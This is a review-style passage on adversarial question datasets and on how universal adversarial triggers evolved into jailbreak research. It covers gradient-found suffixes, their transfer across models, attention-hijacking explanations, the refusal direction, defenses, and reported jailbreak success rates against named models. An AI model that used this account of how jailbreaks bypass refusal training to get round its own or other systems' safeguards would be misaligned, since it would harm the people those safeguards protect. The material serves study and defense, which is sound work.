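*Trick Me If You Can* used its questions mainly to test models, but they could also serve as training data. If a model learns shortcuts from ordinary data, it might learn better ways to answer from questions written to defeat those shortcuts.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning online workers to three groups. All the workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and one wrote with no model present. All received the same base pay, and the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained models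 on equal amounts of data from each group.

Training on adversarial data usually helped models on other adversarial tests. A third model, RoBERTa, gained 6 to 9 percentage points on three of them after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on 6 of those the advantage exceeded 10 points. The main exception was DROP, whose makers had also kept only questions that a model got wrong.

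The bonus seems to have narrowed what people wrote about. Workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about people and dates, which it probably handled well, and more that needed numerical reasoning. Kaushik and colleagues found that a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions usually made better training data than only the ones that had fooled the model, apparently because keeping only those narrowed the data further.

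Eric Wallace and a new group of coauthors, including Williams and Kiela, suspected that one round was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, the task that SNLI tests. One set of workers wrote examples without a model, another wrote against a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A trick that fooled the retrained model in one round might fail in the next, so the third set of workers had to find new ones.

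Training on ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, but the model retrained on adversarial examples eventually did better. On a test that experts wrote without a model, it made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other model. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples were more varied and contained fewer artifacts. A classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 69.7% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones.

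This answers only part of the objection. All the examples and the experts' test concerned the same ten paragraphs. On outside datasets, where Kaushik and colleagues had found losses, the models from all three conditions did about equally well, so the extra rounds produced no gain there. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much to collect. The workers saw no highlights, and Wallace and colleagues left it to future research to test the effect of adding them.

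### Do the questions stay hard?

A question that fooled a model in 2018 may be easy for a later one. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) developed a measure called AdvScore to track this. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a skill for each person or model and a difficulty for each question. If skill and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The method also estimates each question's discriminability, which is how sharply it separates skilled from unskilled answerers.

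The core of the score is the margin, the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average for people or for models. The score shrinks if expert players differ widely in their chances of answering, which may mean that the question is ambiguous, and grows if the question has high discriminability:

score = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

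A positive score means that the question favors people. The score of a dataset is the average over its questions.

| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Trick Me | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Fool Me Twice | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Fool Me Twice contains claims for fact-checking, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. By 2024 both were easier for skilled models than for skilled people. People still did better on the Trick Me questions, but by only 9 percentage points. Those questions had been the most adversarial of the four datasets in 2020, and their score fell sharply over the next four years.

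The 2020 starting point may exaggerate the fall, because the only model in that year's calculation was a retrieval model, and writers had composed two thirds of the Trick Me questions against a retrieval system. The later years added general language models such as GPT-4, which were trained on far more text that probably included many clues that were novel in 2018. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and today's models would probably narrow the margin further or reverse it.

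Sung and colleagues built their own dataset, AdvQA, from 399 questions submitted by trivia writers. Editors and players removed the ambiguous or unnatural ones, which left 182. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for, and GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of "Putin". The writers with the highest AdvScore won prizes, so the dataset's lead on that measure is partly by design. The writing interface shows live interpretations of the model, an idea Sung and colleagues credit to *Trick Me If You Can*, and highlights the words that drive its predictions, which they credit to Feng's 2018 paper.

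### Newer tests built from models' mistakes

Choosing questions because models fail them has since become a common way to build a benchmark. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, then built a family of four related prompts around it. The idea is similar to that of *Trick Me If You Can*, but Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts about AI systems making elementary errors.

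On Humanity's First Exam, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the prompts in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Like the Quizbowl project, this one offers prizes for new failures. A public contest has $50,000 for people who find tasks the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

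The similarly named Humanity's Last Exam has a different aim. It contains 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, according to *A benchmark of expert level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), so most people could not answer them. Its makers removed any question that an AI system answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

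A filter that keeps only the questions models fail can let in bad ones. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question stays. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The review does not show that the filter caused those errors, but such a filter would not catch them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, follows the principle that a test of human-level perception needs separate evidence that people can solve it. Wallace and colleagues had gathered that kind of evidence when they read their questions to Quizbowl players.

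## What did research on jailbreaks take from the triggers paper?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the gradient search from the triggers paper to look for short texts that jailbreak safety-trained models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) trace this method to the original procedure by Wallace, Feng and their coauthors.

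Other researchers start from the 2023 version. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 paper as one of three examples of attacks that add text to a request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) does not cite it.

The original search also worked on newer models. Most of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked did not use the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2023, Subhash and colleagues ran the search against DistilBERT, a small transformer, which they used to classify movie reviews. Five added tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. They also found that the unchanged 2019 trigger for GPT-2 made another language model, OPT-350M, produce racist text.

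### Any input or any model?

In the triggers paper, "universal" meant that a trigger worked on any input. Wallace and colleagues discussed whether it also worked on other models separately, as transfer. Zou and colleagues also named the two properties separately in their title, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. According to Meade and colleagues, however, the 2023 results led people to believe that a trigger found on one model would reliably jailbreak others.

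A trigger that works on every request to one model is a problem for that model's developer. If it also works on other models, an attacker can find it using a model whose weights are public and then use it against one whose weights are secret.

Meade and colleagues tested whether triggers made on one model worked on others, using 13 open models from 2023 and early 2024. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful answers, as judged by another model, and counted any decrease as zero. Six of the models had gone through preference training for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β), triggers made with Zou and colleagues' method on other models had an average effect of zero. Triggers made on either the smaller or the larger Llama 2 chat model did not work on the other. Even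 triggers made for the larger model raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

Some of the other models were much more vulnerable to triggers. Their developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Meade and colleagues built one such model by training a basic version of Llama 2 on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse direct requests almost as well as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them on average, compared with 0%. But triggers broke it faster and more often.

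The type of training is probably not the whole explanation. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted transferred triggers, though it had no preference training for safety.

These results weaken the case that triggers are universal across models, but the triggers did work across inputs, at least on the fine-tuned models. Meade and colleagues made triggers using 25 harmful requests and tried them on 25 new ones. On all four fine-tuned models in this comparison, the triggers increased harmful answers more on the new requests than on the original ones. They also worked on other sets of requests, including requests for hate speech, although the effect was clearly smaller on one set. All the test requests were of similar length, so the triggers might be weaker on longer ones.

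Preference-trained models may still have triggers. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and two of the three on the larger Llama 2 chat model found none that worked in that time. Meade and colleagues say only that such triggers are hard to find reliably. They also reproduced part of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

### Why some triggers work on many requests

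Ben-Tov and colleagues found that some triggers are far more universal than others, even when each is made for a single harmful request. They studied more than 1,000 such triggers for Gemma2-2B, a small safety-trained model. Most worked on more than 2% of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Their explanation concerns attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one token's position to another. Just before the model starts to answer, attention gathers information from the whole input at the last position. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of it came from the trigger:

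dominance = (c · Y) / (Y · Y)

Here Y is the list of numbers that attention outputs at the last position in one layer, and c is the trigger's contribution to Y. The dominance scores for all parts of the input add up to 1. For example, if Y is (4, 2) and the trigger contributes (3, 1), the trigger's dominance is (12 + 2) / (16 + 4) = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for everything else, including the request.

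Jailbreak triggers dominated at least 1.5 times as strongly as other added text, such as random words or instructions about style. More universal triggers also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 triggers, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest, so dominance is only a rough guide to how many requests a trigger will work on. The pattern also held when the analysis included only refused attempts, so it is not just a by-product of success.

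To test whether the jailbreaks depend on this flow of information or only correlate with it, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked it in 1,000 successful cases. The model almost always went back to refusing.

They turned this finding into a defense that weakens the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the final positions.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Largest loss on two tests of usefulness |
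|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 points |

The starting rate is the same for all three models because the researchers chose a mix of attacks in which 60% had succeeded. All the attacks were made against undefended models, so the results do not show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knew about it.

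It is uncertain whether dominance also explains the 2019 triggers. Subhash and colleagues expected DistilBERT's attention weights to be disproportionately high on trigger words but found no conclusive evidence that they were. However, attention weights are only one part of the dominance score, and a sentiment classifier has no refusals for a trigger to override.

Ball and colleagues studied both kinds of generality, which they call transfer within a model and transfer between models. They made 10,000 triggers for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every trigger on all the other requests.

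Within a model, the best predictor of a trigger's success was how far it moved the model away from refusal. This was measured using the refusal direction, which is the average of the model's internal numbers on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. It has that name because adding it to the model's internal numbers can make the model refuse even harmless requests. When a trigger's push away from this direction was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and 35 times as high on Llama 2, with the other two models in between.

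A trigger made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on a similar request than on an unrelated one, and similarity between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. This fits the attention results, since the subject of the request should matter little if the trigger crowds out the request before the model answers. It also sets these triggers apart from the SNLI ones, which worked mainly because of dataset artifacts.

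Triggers made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen2.5 than Qwen's triggers did to Llama. Qwen's triggers worked on Llama so rarely that Ball and colleagues could not identify what predicted success.

### Triggers that read like English

At the end of the triggers paper, Wallace and colleagues hoped that later researchers would find grammatical triggers, triggers that work anywhere in the input, and triggers that cause errors on unrelated tasks. They had already made some progress toward triggers that work anywhere. Their SQuAD trigger for "why" questions, which they had designed for the beginning of a paragraph, succeeded 31.6% of the time there and 37.4% of the time at the end.

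Making triggers grammatical proved harder. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, built directly on the 2019 method but drew their phrases from a program trained to produce ordinary text. They compared eight-word triggers from both methods on the same classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

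| Examples | No trigger | 2019 method | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00 | 15.51 | 26.95 |
| Negative reviews | 82.57 | 2.85 | 8.55 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52 | 0.00 | 3.26 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83 | 23.02 | 26.78 |

The natural triggers were nearly as strong as the others. In 2019, models had still classified contradictions well when attacked with single words, but they failed against eight-word triggers of either kind.

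The SNLI results are less convincing than they look, because adding a longer phrase to the hypothesis can change the right answer. One of the natural triggers mentions women taking a photo last month. If the premise doesn't describe this, a hypothesis that begins with the trigger may no longer follow from it. The reviews are a better test, since Song and colleagues kept sentiment words out of those triggers.

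The new triggers were also only fairly natural. Online workers judged them more natural than the old ones in 78% of comparisons. When shown one text at a time, the workers rated 44% of the new triggers as natural, compared with 23% of the old ones and 83% of real text. The demand for grammatical triggers has been about half met, and the new triggers are somewhat weaker than the old ones.

The wish for triggers that work across tasks took longer to fulfil. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Zeyu Feng and colleagues, 2026) found one fixed text for each of four open models from 2024. Added to ordinary questions, these texts lowered scores on nine benchmarks by 40.2 percentage points on average. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, among other things, and the researchers had not used any of them to find the texts. The texts make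 the models less useful rather than making them produce forbidden content.

Wu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as background and run its method for comparison. The 2019 method barely changed the models' scores, raising them by an average of 0.4 points, while Zou and colleagues' version lowered them by 24.3 points. The comparison is a weak test of the older method because each method kept its original goal, and the 2019 search was not designed to lower scores on many tasks at once.

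### How robust are current models?

One defense is to train a model on the triggers that fool it. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier, generating new triggers after each round. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, still far below its accuracy of roughly 90% without triggers.

Developers of chat models now combine refusal training with other safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Institutes and companies test these safeguards against many kinds of jailbreaks. Only some of these jailbreaks are found with gradients, which require white-box access.

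Safeguards against jailbreaks have improved, but unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports that the second took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the first. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) added that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much more resistant, which Davies took as a sign that safety gains come from investment in safeguards. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

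*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. It uses "universal" in the 2019 paper's sense but adds a threshold: the jailbreak must work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI held back some known attacks, so these figures do not guarantee safety.

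Both kinds of generality still occur in recent models with weak safeguards. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which shows transfer between models, though closely related ones. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) showed universality across inputs. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but one short text, reused without changes, raised this to as much as 99.4%.

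The newest closed models resist jailbreaks much better. In the November 2026 results of *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, a single jailbreak attempt on requests about chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. A low rate per attempt protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give about even odds of at least one success in 50 tries, unless the developer noticed the attempts and cut off access first.
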